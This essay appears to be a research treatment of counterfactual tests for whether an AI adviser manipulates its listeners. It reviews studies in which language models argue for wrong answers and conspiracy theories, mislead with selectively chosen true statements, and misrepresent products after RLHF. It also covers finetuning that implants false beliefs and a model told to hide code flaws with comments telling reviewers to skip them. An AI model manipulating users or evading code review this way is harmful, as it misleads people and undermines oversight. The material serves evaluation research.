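The written rule already protects an honest adviser that passes on a misleading trial, because it varies the trial's result and not whether the visits work. If a researcher forged the trial, nothing that happened to real patients could have changed the report, so the official's belief tracks the report but not whether the visits work. Passing the adviser still seems right if nobody could have detected the forgery, but it seems too generous if the journal had published a retraction that the adviser never looked for. In that case, the tester should treat the retraction as part of the evidence and compare what happens with and without it, which she can do only if she knows about it.

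Mathematical proof is the extreme case. An adviser tells the official that in any group of 13 patients at least two were born in the same month, because there are only twelve months. The official follows the argument and becomes certain. No set of birth records could make the claim false, so swapping the records will not change her mind, and the adviser fails a yes-or-no test. The adviser passes under the graded rule, since the warranted change is zero, but so would an adviser that merely insisted. Moral truths, if they are also necessary, raise the same difficulty. For proofs, the tester can learn more by changing the argument, having the adviser offer the same reasoning about a group of 12, where the conclusion does not follow. A listener who understood the proof will object, while one who relied on the adviser's confidence probably won't.

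| Case | Evidence swap | Aim swap | Intuitive verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable implanter | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Flattery behind a sound claim | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Fear behind a sound claim | Pass | Pass | Depends on whether the fear fits the danger |
| Deference to a reliable oracle | Pass | Pass | Disputed |
| Green, with fully informed voters | Pass | Pass | Fail, on Klenk's view |
| Ten favourable trials, one reversed | Fail if the belief must flip; otherwise an empty pass | Pass | Pass |
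| Honest report of a misleading trial | Pass; fail if the tester varies the truth | Pass | Pass |
| Proof in mathematics | Fail if the belief must flip; otherwise an empty pass | Pass | Pass |

The proposed extra conditions are meant to remove wrong passes. They cannot correct wrong failures, because adding a condition only makes the test harder to pass. Correcting those failures requires better comparisons, such as reversing several trials or altering the argument.

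### Requiring reasons that the listener can check

One such condition concerns how the official came to her belief. After the conversation, she must be able to state her reasons and check them without the adviser's help. A tester could ask her why she thinks the visits work, then give her an altered trial report and ask what would follow from it.

The implanter fails this, unless the official invents reasons afterwards, as people sometimes do. The flatterer may pass, because the official can recite the trial's figures even if much of their confidence came from the compliment. To find out whether it did, the tester has to remove the compliment and keep the figures. In the example above, the official's credence after a favourable trial would drop from 0.75 to 0.60.

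That drop also shows that the condition can leave a listener less accurate, since without the flattery her credence is further from what the evidence warrants. A better explanation might close the gap, but some listeners will not follow any explanation. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Kelly, who wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden. In the example, there is ample evidence in Biden's favour, but Bart's views about whom to trust let him take in only the evidence for Donald Trump. So Kelly appeals to Bart's enthusiasm for donkeys and his firm belief that anyone associated with donkeys belongs in office. Klenk is unsure whether this is manipulation. A strict process condition rules out Kelly's appeal, which leaves Bart with the conclusion that the evidence supports less well.

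The condition also does little to prevent selective disclosure. An adviser can still mislead the official by giving three true, checkable reasons and leaving out the fourth, a tactic known as paltering.

Its biggest drawback is that it rules out deference, which people rely on constantly. Even if the official reads the trial herself, she trusts the researchers to have counted the readmissions honestly and the statisticians to have chosen a suitable method. If she must have reasons she can check, she still defers, but to the researchers and statisticians instead of the adviser.

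Deference can also be a response to evidence. Suppose later trials have shown that the oracle was right about 95 per cent of health programmes, and that it was equally reliable on those that worked and those that didn't. If the oracle's answer is now that home visits work, the official should raise her probability that they do from 0.5 to 0.95. If it had been right about only 60 per cent, she should raise it to 0.60. Her deference is well founded if it follows the record in this way, and a tester can check this by giving different listeners different records. If the official judges such programmes correctly 70 per cent of the time when she reads the trials alone, making her rely on her own reading would lead to about 25 more mistakes in every hundred decisions.

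Neil Levy's reply to Grundmann, *Nudging is Giving Testimony* (Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective), would put some nudges in the same category. If a nudge is a kind of testimony, it can give the person nudged the same sort of reason as another person's word. This is plausible for a recommendation placed prominently on a form, but much less plausible in the implanter case, because the official does not know that anyone has told her anything.

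One argument against deferring to the oracle is that its record covers only questions that somebody could later check, while the official may be asking about effects twenty years away. An oracle could also build a good record so that people believe a later lie, like the man in Gorin's case who first earns his victim's trust. The official also cannot tell when the oracle's answer does not fit her city. For example, the trial may have enrolled only patients who lived with a relative. Someone who read the trial report could notice this and wonder about patients who live alone, but someone who has only a percentage could not.

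The oracle's record gives the official a good reason to believe that the visits work, even though it does not explain why they work. This answers an objection based on Massimo Renzo's account of manipulation, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Renzo holds that manipulation can lead people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason, and one might say that the official likewise has the right belief for the wrong reason.

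The practical objections are stronger, but they mostly concern what the official can do with her belief and what happens if the oracle changes. They do not show that the oracle wronged her. It seems reasonable to count deference as legitimate if the listener knows she is deferring and would become less confident if her source's track record got worse. By this standard, the oracle's influence is legitimate and the implanter's is not. A tester who accepts it should separately record how many listeners could restate the reasons, because those who could not are less protected if the oracle becomes unreliable.

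### Asking why the influencer chose the method

Green still passes the test, since fully informed voters can restate and check everything she tells them. If something is wrong, it is how she chose her arguments.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk says that an influencer manipulates someone if it uses a method to get her to do, think or feel something and disregards whether the method reveals to her whatever reasons she has for it. A method reveals reasons if it helps her to respond to them because she recognises them. Both feelings and arguments can do this, so a frightening picture of a real danger may reveal reasons. Klenk's manipulators are careless only about whether the method reveals reasons, and may plan everything else carefully.

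*Interpersonal Manipulation* also does not require an influencer to care about the listener's interests. It gives the example of a marketer who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a new medicine. The marketer need not care about the people who walk past it.

Klenk's typical manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it had not revealed the listener's reasons. This suggests adding another counterfactual to the test, under which an influencer fails if it would have used its method even if the method had revealed no reasons. The implanter fails because it uses a method that reveals none. The flatterer's compliments fail for the same reason. An adviser that showed the official the trial to inform her passes, because it would not have shown her the trial if the trial had given her no information about the visits.

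Green fails the test with ordinary voters, because she would have used empty slogans if they had won votes. With fully informed voters, slogans would not have worked, so she would have chosen something else if her arguments had revealed no reasons. She therefore passes again, but only because her voters are fully informed, which is no credit to her.

Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* raises a similar problem. It imagines someone who can influence Mr Spock, the supremely logical character in *Star Trek*, only through written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, so the counterfactual could never show that anyone had manipulated him, which Klenk thinks is wrong. He therefore adds a second condition, that if the influencer had chosen a given method, that method would have revealed reasons. Violating either condition is enough for manipulation. But every proof also meets the second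 condition, so a cynic who influences Spock still doesn't count as manipulating him. Read literally, the second condition would also count an adviser as manipulative if it tried hard to explain the trial but only confused the official.

A better repair is to hold the method's effectiveness fixed and ask whether the influencer would still have used it if it had revealed no reasons. Green would have, but a candidate who wanted voters to see the merits of her policies would not. To test an AI adviser this way, a tester could offer it two messages, one that explains the trial to the official and one that flatters her, and tell it that both will influence her equally. An adviser that chose between them more or less at random would be indifferent in Klenk's sense, though an adviser might also choose the explanation only because it recognised the test.

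The condition on method has other drawbacks. It requires asking why the influencer acted, which the two swaps did not. Klenk reduces this difficulty by looking at functions instead of intentions. A video recommender may have the function of keeping people watching, whatever its designers intended, and a goal of revealing reasons explains none of its choices. But he acknowledges that applying the counterfactual analysis in practice needs more work, and that his view could classify too many generative AI systems as manipulative. An adviser trained to win users' approval might explain trials clearly only because users like clear explanations. It would then fail the condition, however accurate its listeners' beliefs became.

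Failing the test would not show that the influence was wrong. Parents often use whatever method will get a young child to put on shoes, without caring whether it reveals a reason to the child, and Klenk suspects that manipulation in his sense is often permissible.

Green's indifference also may not harm her fully informed voters, who believe what the evidence supports for reasons they can check. The danger is that she would treat less informed voters differently. A tester who doesn't know Green's motives can still check for this by repeating the evidence swap with listeners who know less, because Green's arguments would then stop following the merits of the policies.

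### A necessary sign among others

The remaining option is to keep the test unchanged but treat passing it as necessary but not sufficient for legitimate influence. The implanter, the flatterer and Green would then no longer be counterexamples, because a pass would not imply legitimacy. However, a company could not cite a pass as clearance for its adviser. It would also need evidence about the process or the choice of method, which has the drawbacks already described.

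Retreating to the claim that passing is necessary makes wrong failures more serious, because a single legitimate influence that fails would refute it. Under yes-or-no scoring, the ten trials and the proof are both such cases. The graded rule avoids these counterexamples, but only by passing everyone when the warranted change is close to zero. In such cases the tester should report that the swap gave no verdict and try a larger or different change.

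Even then, some acceptable influence does not track the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions plays that work on an audience's emotions and games in which players mislead each other, and neither has to involve wrongdoing. The claim that tracking is necessary must therefore be limited to settings like the official's, where someone has come for advice about what is true.

A failed swap doesn't prove manipulation either. The encyclopedia also reports Felicia Ackerman's view that manipulation is associated with a loose collection of features, none of which is necessary or sufficient. If she is right, a tester has no single feature to measure. Anne Barnhill, cited in the same entry, suggests that in applied ethics it often matters less to agree on a definition than to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. In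 the official's case, the tester can report how much less her credence changed than was warranted, which is a fault in the advice whether or not anyone calls it manipulation.

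## Running the test on human listeners when the answer is known

Each listener can hear a piece of advice fresh only once, so a tester has to compare the averages of randomly assigned groups. She can learn the average effect of a swap this way, but not how it would have affected the official.

She can still set limits on how many people's answers depended on the adviser's aim. Suppose 82 per cent of one group answer a question correctly when the adviser argues for the right answer, and 55 per cent of another group do so when it argues for the wrong one. Then the adviser's aim determined whether at least 27 people in every hundred answered correctly. The true figure could be as high as 63, because some people might react against the adviser and get the question right only when it argues for the wrong answer. The data don't show which people were affected.

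Checkable questions are the easiest place to start, because the tester can mark the answers without relying on the adviser or on anyone's interpretation of the evidence.

### A quiz with an adviser on either side

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,242 people, of whom 354 were persuaders and 888 were quiz takers. The quiz had ten two-choice questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, while the rest exchanged messages with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they argued for. The quiz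 takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and that its input might not help them.

People working alone got 70.2 per cent of the answers right. With the AI, they got 82.4 per cent right when it argued for the right answer and 55.1 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, the figures were 78.0 and 62.4 per cent. The aim effect is the difference between the two figures, which is 27.3 points for the AI and 15.6 for the humans.

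We can also fix the answer the AI argues for, call it A, and vary whether A is right. When A is right, 82.4 per cent of people choose it, and when it is wrong, 55.1 per cent choose the other answer, which leaves 44.9 per cent choosing A. People are therefore 82.4 − 44.9 = 37.5 points more likely to accept the AI's answer when it is right. The same calculation gives 78.0 − 37.6 = 40.4 points for the human persuaders and 70.2 − 29.8 = 40.4 points for people working alone.

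A follow-up study used another model, DeepSeek v3, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The table includes this study and its own group of people who worked alone. Liu and colleagues report the accuracies, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Adviser | % right when it argues for the right answer | % right when it argues for the wrong answer | Aim effect (points) | Difference made by the truth, side held fixed (points) |
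|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2 | 70.2 | 0 | 40.4 |
| Paid human | 78.0 | 62.4 | 15.6 | 40.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 | 55.1 | 27.3 | 37.5 |
| None (follow-up) | 75.3 | 75.3 | 0 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek v3 (follow-up) | 83.6 | 57.8 | 25.8 | 41.4 |

The last column assumes that right and wrong answers are interchangeable, meaning that they do not differ in any other way that makes people choose them. The assumption is needed because nobody changed the evidence on any question, so the truth varies only from one question to another. If the adviser argues for Canberra as the capital of Australia and, on a different question, for Rio de Janeiro as the capital of Brazil, the calculation treats Rio as if it were Canberra in a world where Canberra was not the capital. The assumption is doubtful for questions about illusions, where the wrong answer is presumably the one that looks right. The result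 is closer to Roush's two conditions than to an evidence swap. When the AI argues for an answer, listeners have a 0.824 chance of accepting it if it is true and a 0.551 chance of not accepting it if it is false, both well short of her 0.95.

The sizes are also less exact than they look. Liu and colleagues separately report compliance, or how often people gave the answer that the AI argued for. When that answer was right, compliance was 88.6 per cent. With two options, this should equal the accuracy, but it is six points higher than the reported 82.4 per cent. The forecasting questions may explain the gap, if their answers were still unknown when the sides were randomly assigned. Recalculating from the compliance rates gives aim effects of about 34 points for the AI and 20 for the humans, so the AI's effect is still clearly larger.

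For a listener who ignored her adviser completely, the aim effect would have been zero and the truth would have changed her answers by 40.4 points. Neither the humans nor the AI improved on that. By a rough calculation, the drop to 37.5 with Claude could be chance, but the drop with DeepSeek was 9.2 points. Advice of this kind can easily do more harm than good to people who already know a lot, because an honest adviser can't improve an answer that would have been right anyway, while a misleading one can make it wrong.

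### How much of the tracking comes from the listener

The quiz takers' answers still followed the truth fairly well when the AI was arguing with them, but they followed it just as well when people worked alone. This suggests that the result came mostly from people's own knowledge rather than from the AI.

Harder questions support this reading. Jones and colleagues wrote 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts on which people did no better than chance, averaging 49 per cent. In their first experiment, 123 students discussed some of these with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. In the last conversation, the model always argued against the student's original answer. It persuaded 76 per cent of students when its answer was right and 82 per cent when its answer was wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. Students got 51 per cent of these questions right before the conversation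 and 47 per cent afterwards. With little knowledge of their own, they followed the model about as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

Testing with questions whose answers the listeners partly know will therefore make the adviser look safer than it is. The official asked about readmissions because she knows little about them, so the test questions should be about equally unfamiliar to the listeners.

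The same experiments are also relevant to deference, which seemed legitimate as long as the listener's confidence follows her source's record of being right. Jones and colleagues compared assistants that had been right in every earlier conversation with assistants that had been wrong in every one. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent. Listeners' trust can follow an adviser's record, but only if they are shown it, and people who seek advice rarely find out so promptly whether it was right.

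Some of Liu and colleagues' quiz takers stayed at least 80 per cent confident of the right answer while the AI argued against it. They became less willing to follow the AI, and its success rate fell from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. Over the ten questions, the AI's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while its success in arguing for right answers did not decline significantly. A person who hears honest and dishonest advice from the same source learns to distrust it, so a test with many questions per person may understate the aim effect on someone who consults the adviser only once.

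### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

The quiz scored answers as right or wrong, but *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100, which is closer to the official's credence. Each of the 2,724 American participants described a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and the researchers kept only people whose starting belief was between 25 and 75. They then randomly assigned OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue for or against the theory.

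They ran this three times. Two of the studies used instructions that allowed the model to lie and invent evidence, one with a version that had lost nearly all its safeguards through further training and the other with the standard model. The third study instructed the standard model to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. Since the evidence in the world was the same whichever side the model took, the gap between the two groups is an aim effect. The table gives this gap as the sum of the two movements.

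| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | Aim effect (arithmetic) | Average accuracy of claims, for / against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 | 25.8 | 70 / 79 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 24.8 | 77 / 89 |
| Standard, told to argue truthfully | +4.8 | −11.2 | 16.0 | 90 / 91 |

In the first two rows, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and OpenAI's safeguards made no significant difference. Most of these theories are probably false, so if the better-supported side had an advantage in argument, it should have appeared here. It did not appear on average, but it did among the largest changes. With the safeguards removed, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 8 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

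The experiments cannot show an evidence effect, because no group discussed a theory for which the evidence was different. They also had no group that skipped the conversation, so the separate rises and falls rest on comparing people before and after it. The gap between the two sides doesn't depend on that comparison.

Telling the model to be truthful reduced the aim effect by about a third. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15 per cent of conversations where the model was instructed to promote the theory but didn't, in which belief fell by 14.4 points on average. Across all the conversations with that instruction, belief rose by an average of 4.8 points, so it must have risen by about 8 points where the model did argue for the theory. Costello and colleagues describe this as a 67 per cent reduction from the standard model, but 8 is about two-thirds of the standard model's 11.9,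 so 67 per cent seems to be the share of the effect that remained.

A tester should report both figures. The 4.8 is the result across all cases where someone gives this adviser a bad aim, including those where it refuses, and the 8 is the result for a listener when the adviser accepts the aim.

### Misleading people with true statements

The last column of the table shows why 16 points remained. Costello and colleagues used an AI system with web access to check each claim separately and score it from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true). With the truthfulness instruction, claims for the theories averaged 90 and claims against them averaged 91, so the two advisers were about equally accurate even though their listeners' beliefs ended up far apart.

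The model was apparently paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. According to Costello and colleagues, it emphasised suggestive facts, left out context, and placed true claims side by side so that they implied something false. In the official's case, suppose the trial found no benefit and the adviser is trying to get the visits funded. It could say that patients liked the visits, that an older study found fewer readmissions, and that several other cities pay for similar programmes. All of this might be true, but the official would come away with a false impression because the adviser never mentioned the trial.

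Checking an adviser's claims one by one will not catch paltering, because the fault lies in which claims the adviser chose to make. Listeners did not seem to notice it either. With the safeguards removed, people who heard the case for their conspiracy theory rated the strength of the arguments at 4.11 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.84 among people who heard the case against it. The first group's trust in AI also rose more. An aim swap can catch paltering because it measures only the listener's final belief.

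Truthfulness instructions can still be useful. Removing false claims made the model much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, probably because there isn't much true material in their favour. Such an instruction might achieve much less on the home visits, or on any question where both sides have plenty of true things to say.

### More persuasive, less accurate

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied questions of that kind on a much larger scale. In its experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models that was instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

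The most effective instruction, to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim. But accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

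Despite these figures, the evidence suggests that lying was not what made the models persuasive. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims quickly, since a model that has to produce 20 facts in a few minutes probably runs out of good ones.

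An adviser trained to be persuasive may become less accurate without anyone intending it. A fact-check would detect that, but it would miss an adviser that misleads people with true statements. A tester needs to both check the claims and run the swaps, because an adviser could do well on either and badly on the other.

### Reading transcripts instead of measuring beliefs

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive. Software that reads an adviser's conversations and looks for manipulation would be much cheaper, and several research groups have built such detectors. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) checked whether the detectors' scores matched changes in listeners' beliefs. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, which could be harmful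 or helpful to the person. Participants rated a related belief before and after the conversation.

The researchers had GPT-4o apply the prompts from four existing detection systems to every transcript, then compared the scores with how much each person's beliefs changed. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04, which is practically zero. The ninth, an overall rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of 0.14. Shen and colleagues point out that the detectors may still be good at their intended task of spotting manipulative language, even though they do not measure its effect.

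Akbulut and colleagues found something similar with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In conversations about public policy, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained tactics such as appeals to guilt or false urgency when it had explicit instructions to use them, compared with 8.8 per cent when it had only a covert goal. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, perhaps because people found them off-putting.

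Asking a language model to predict the change in belief directly worked better. Four models, given the transcript and the person's starting belief, made predictions that correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46. Their average error was still 14 to 17 points on the 100-point scale, about the size of the effects in the conspiracy experiments. A tester might use such predictions to decide which advisers to test first.

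Even perfect predictions of belief change could not replace the test. An honest adviser that explains a favourable trial well will also change beliefs a lot, and predicting the size of that change does not show whether the evidence warranted it.

Simulating listeners can change the behaviour researchers want to measure. When Akbulut and colleagues generated conversations with artificial participants, the model used more manipulative tactics than it had with real people.

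### The models are old

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek v3, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are several generations behind the systems that people consult in late 2026. The aim effect of 27.3 points comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a short text chat where it was told to mislead people half the time. A newer model might be more persuasive, or it might refuse the task more often.

Jones and colleagues come closest to repeating the quiz, but OpenAI has since deprecated the model they used in their first experiment. Akbulut and colleagues tested a newer model on 10,101 people, but asked them about public policies, invented investment funds and invented food supplements, so there were no correct answers to score. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers, but did not compare true claims with false ones. No one seems to have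 published a repeat of the quiz with a model released in 2026.

A result for one version of a model may not hold for the next, even if the update is small and the name stays the same. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would increase persuasion by about 1.6 points, less than half the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o they tested.

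### A short protocol

The basic design has five groups. The tester chooses claims that her listeners know very little about, half of them known to be true and half known to be false. Two groups discuss true claims and two discuss false ones. Within each pair, the adviser argues for the claim in one group and against it in the other. The fifth group rates the same claims without a conversation, which shows how much the listeners already knew. Each person discusses only one claim. The conversations should be live, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

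The number of people needed depends on the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the spread is 25 points, as before, and the true aim effect is zero. For a 90 per cent chance of passing at the usual 5 per cent error rate, the test needs about 2 × 25² × (1.645 + 1.645)² / 5², or 541 people per group. That makes about 2,700 across all groups, close to the number in the three conspiracy experiments combined. If the true effect is 3 points, each group needs nearly 2,700 people, because the effect is only 2 points below the tolerance. Jones and colleagues planned for 120 people in their first experiment, which was enough to detect very large effects but far too few to rule out a small one.

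The tester should measure beliefs straight after the conversation and again when people would act on them. In one of Hackenburg and colleagues' studies, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained after a month. Delaying the measurement is ethically problematic, though, because some people stay misled in the meantime. Costello and colleagues corrected their participants immediately, with a second conversation that brought belief in the conspiracy theory below its starting level, but they therefore couldn't measure how long the false belief would have lasted. The tester can avoid this conflict by using harmless claims for the delayed measurement, such as which of two old bridges is longer.

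Some people will drop out, and the rate may differ between groups. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of participants after assignment, with some signs that the rate differed between conditions. They repeated their analyses assuming that the missing people had not changed their minds, and the main results held. The tester should do the same. The main analysis should also include conversations in which the adviser refused to pursue its aim, with a separate figure for those in which it complied.

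She should report the average credence in each of the five groups, with intervals, and the tolerance she set beforehand. She should also report the exact version of the model, its instructions, the accuracy of its claims, and how often it refused. She should say who the listeners were and what they discussed, because Akbulut and colleagues found that the same model had its strongest effects on financial questions and its weakest on health, and that results in India mostly differed from those in Britain and the United States. The official would therefore learn very little about advice on home visits from a pass on investment advice in London.

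## Changing what the adviser has seen or believes

In the quiz and conspiracy experiments, the researchers told the adviser which side to argue. Advisers usually get no such instruction, and the official wants to know what hers would have said if the trial had come out the other way. To find out, a tester has to change the evidence that reaches the adviser. Some of it is in the prompt, the text the adviser receives along with the question, and the rest comes from training. The tester can also compare what the adviser asserts with the adviser's own estimate.

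These tests don't need human listeners at first. A tester can ask an AI adviser a question, discard the conversation, and ask again with a different trial attached. This lets her compare the adviser with itself instead of comparing groups. Its answers vary a little from run to run, so she should repeat each version several times. The result shows only how the trial affects the adviser's message, not how a listener responds to it.

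### Altered documents in the prompt

The simplest procedure is to write a second version of the trial report with the result reversed. The tester has to change the result everywhere it appears, including the abstract, the tables and the discussion, and leave the rest alone. She then asks the same question with each version attached. It is safer to ask for a probability after the advice, or in a separate run, because an adviser that has just given one may write more carefully than usual.

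Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran what amounts to an evidence swap in *Machine Bullshit*. A shopping assistant had private information about three products, while the customer could see only their prices and asked for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. The researchers altered the assistant's information about the cheapest product to show that it had the feature, to show that it lacked it, or to leave the feature out, which gave 3,600 scenarios. Another language model then read each reply and recorded what the assistant had claimed.

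They tested two small models from Meta before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Here it rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature. The last column is the difference between the first two.

| Model | Product has it (%) | Product lacks it (%) | No information (%) | Evidence effect (points) |
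|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b, before RLHF | 87.5 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 75.7 |
| Llama-3-8b, after | 97.8 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 29.9 |
| Llama-2-7b, before RLHF | 76.5 | 18.8 | 22.3 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2-7b, after | 94.5 | 70.9 | 79.1 | 23.6 |

A tester who looked only at products with the feature would conclude that the training had improved both models. The damage appears when the evidence is unfavourable or missing. Nobody told the assistant to mislead anyone, so an aim swap that changed only its instructions might not have revealed the problem.

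The products were entries in a data set, so the models had no reason to doubt what they read about them. But an adviser may already know a good deal about home visits.

### Ten pairs, worked through

Suppose a tester writes ten pairs of prompts, one pair for each of ten health programmes. Every prompt contains one trial report, and every trial has the same error rates as the official's. Programmes 1 to 8 are made up. Programmes 9 and 10 are real and well known. The adviser learned about three earlier trials of each in training, all favourable. All the numbers here are invented.

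| Pair | Stated probability, trial found a benefit | Stated probability, trial found none | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.806 | 0.328 | 0.478 |

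The evidence effect on the adviser's stated probability is 0.806 − 0.328 = 0.478, while the warranted change is 0.625. On average, the adviser seems to ignore about a quarter of what the trials show. The effect is 0.576 for the made-up programmes, which is close to what it should be, but only 0.085 for the well-known ones.

Part of that gap is justified. Someone who starts at 0.5 and learns of three independent favourable trials should reach 0.964. A fourth favourable trial should raise that to 0.988, and an unfavourable one should lower it to 0.794, so the warranted change for programmes 9 and 10 is about 0.19 rather than 0.625. The adviser still moved less than half the warranted amount.

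The adviser doesn't clearly pass even on the made-up programmes. The shortfall averages 0.049, just inside a tolerance of 0.05, but with only eight pairs its 90 per cent interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.08. The tester needs more pairs before she can say that the adviser is within the tolerance.

### When the adviser doesn't believe the document

The rest of the shortfall on programmes 9 and 10 could come from a fault in the adviser, such as favouring well-known programmes and playing down bad news about them. Or the adviser might remember what the real trial found, notice that the report it was given has the opposite result, and conclude that the report is wrong. In that case, it would score lower on the test for using good judgement.

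The probabilities alone can't distinguish these explanations. In a separate run with no document attached, the tester can ask the adviser about the trial and how likely the programme is to work. In another run, she can show it the altered report and ask whether anything looks wrong. If the adviser names the real result, the pair is weak evidence about tracking and she should drop it. She has to fix this rule in advance, like the tolerance.

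The opposite error is also possible, because a model can go along with a document without being convinced by it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had one model write 20 standing instructions for each false claim, making them as convincing as possible, and used the most effective. With these instructions, Llama 3.3 70B generally used all but the most absurd claims when it wrote code or made rough estimates. But it often gave up a claim when another model argued against it for four turns, and tended to do the same when told to answer from first principles. An altered trial report might likewise produce a large evidence effect in the adviser's first answer and a much smaller one once the official objects. The tester should include an objection in some of the conversations, worded identically for both versions of the trial.

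She can avoid most of this trouble by using trials that can't be in the adviser's training data, either invented ones or real ones from after the data ends. The official's trial may be one of these. But the test then covers only how the adviser handles new documents. It misses the many cases where people ask for advice without attaching anything and the adviser answers from what it learned in training.

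### Training a copy to believe something else

A deeper method changes what the adviser has learned. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes how. The researchers first write a detailed account of a world in which the false claim is true. A language model then lists the kinds of document that would mention the claim in that world, such as news stories, textbooks and academic papers, and writes many of each, criticising and revising its drafts. Finally, the researchers continue training the target model on typically 40,000 of these documents, as if they were part of its original training data.

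In the home-visits example, a tester would train one copy of the adviser on documents from a world in which the trials found fewer readmissions, and another on documents from a world in which readmissions were the same with and without visits. She would then ask both copies the official's question, with nothing attached. The difference between their answers estimates the evidence effect of what the adviser learned in training.

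There are two reasons to train two copies instead of comparing one copy with the original. First, the original may already believe one of the two results more firmly than training could make a copy believe the other. Second, training on a narrow subject changes more than the intended belief. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that such training leaves strong biases in a model's internal activity, which can be used to identify the subject of the training with simple tools. Two copies trained on similar documents would share many of these side effects, so the effects should partly cancel out when the copies are compared.

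The documents should report the trials without concluding whether home visits work. A copy that has read the conclusion 40,000 times can just repeat it, so the tester would learn nothing about how the adviser gets from evidence to advice. Leaving the conclusion out is hard, because a claim influences a model's other reasoning most when the documents are varied and spell out its background and implications. Varied documents about failed trials will naturally mention that the programme failed.

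### How deep the new belief goes

The method works for many claims but not all. Wang and colleagues tested it mainly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, with false claims that ranged from recent news events to absurdities. In their strictest test, they showed the trained model both the true and the false account and asked which was more likely. The less plausible the false claim was to begin with, the less often the model chose it. They trained one copy on the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used the cube when solving a physics problem, but recognised that the cube was wrong when it saw both laws.

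In another of their experiments, the false claim was that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment telling them to ignore it. The researchers had instructed the model to hide flaws in its code, and it sometimes added such comments, as if it believed the claim. Yet when asked to choose between the true and false accounts, it almost never chose the false one. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, concludes that language models don't have crisp beliefs that are easy to check, only "a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies".

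Slocum and colleagues tested the method more thoroughly with 24 false claims. Unlike claims placed in the prompt, most of the trained-in ones survived debate and instructions to reason from first principles, and the models often argued back. Giving a trained copy of Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, more time to think about six of the claims didn't change its answers much. The exceptions were again claims that contradicted basic knowledge.

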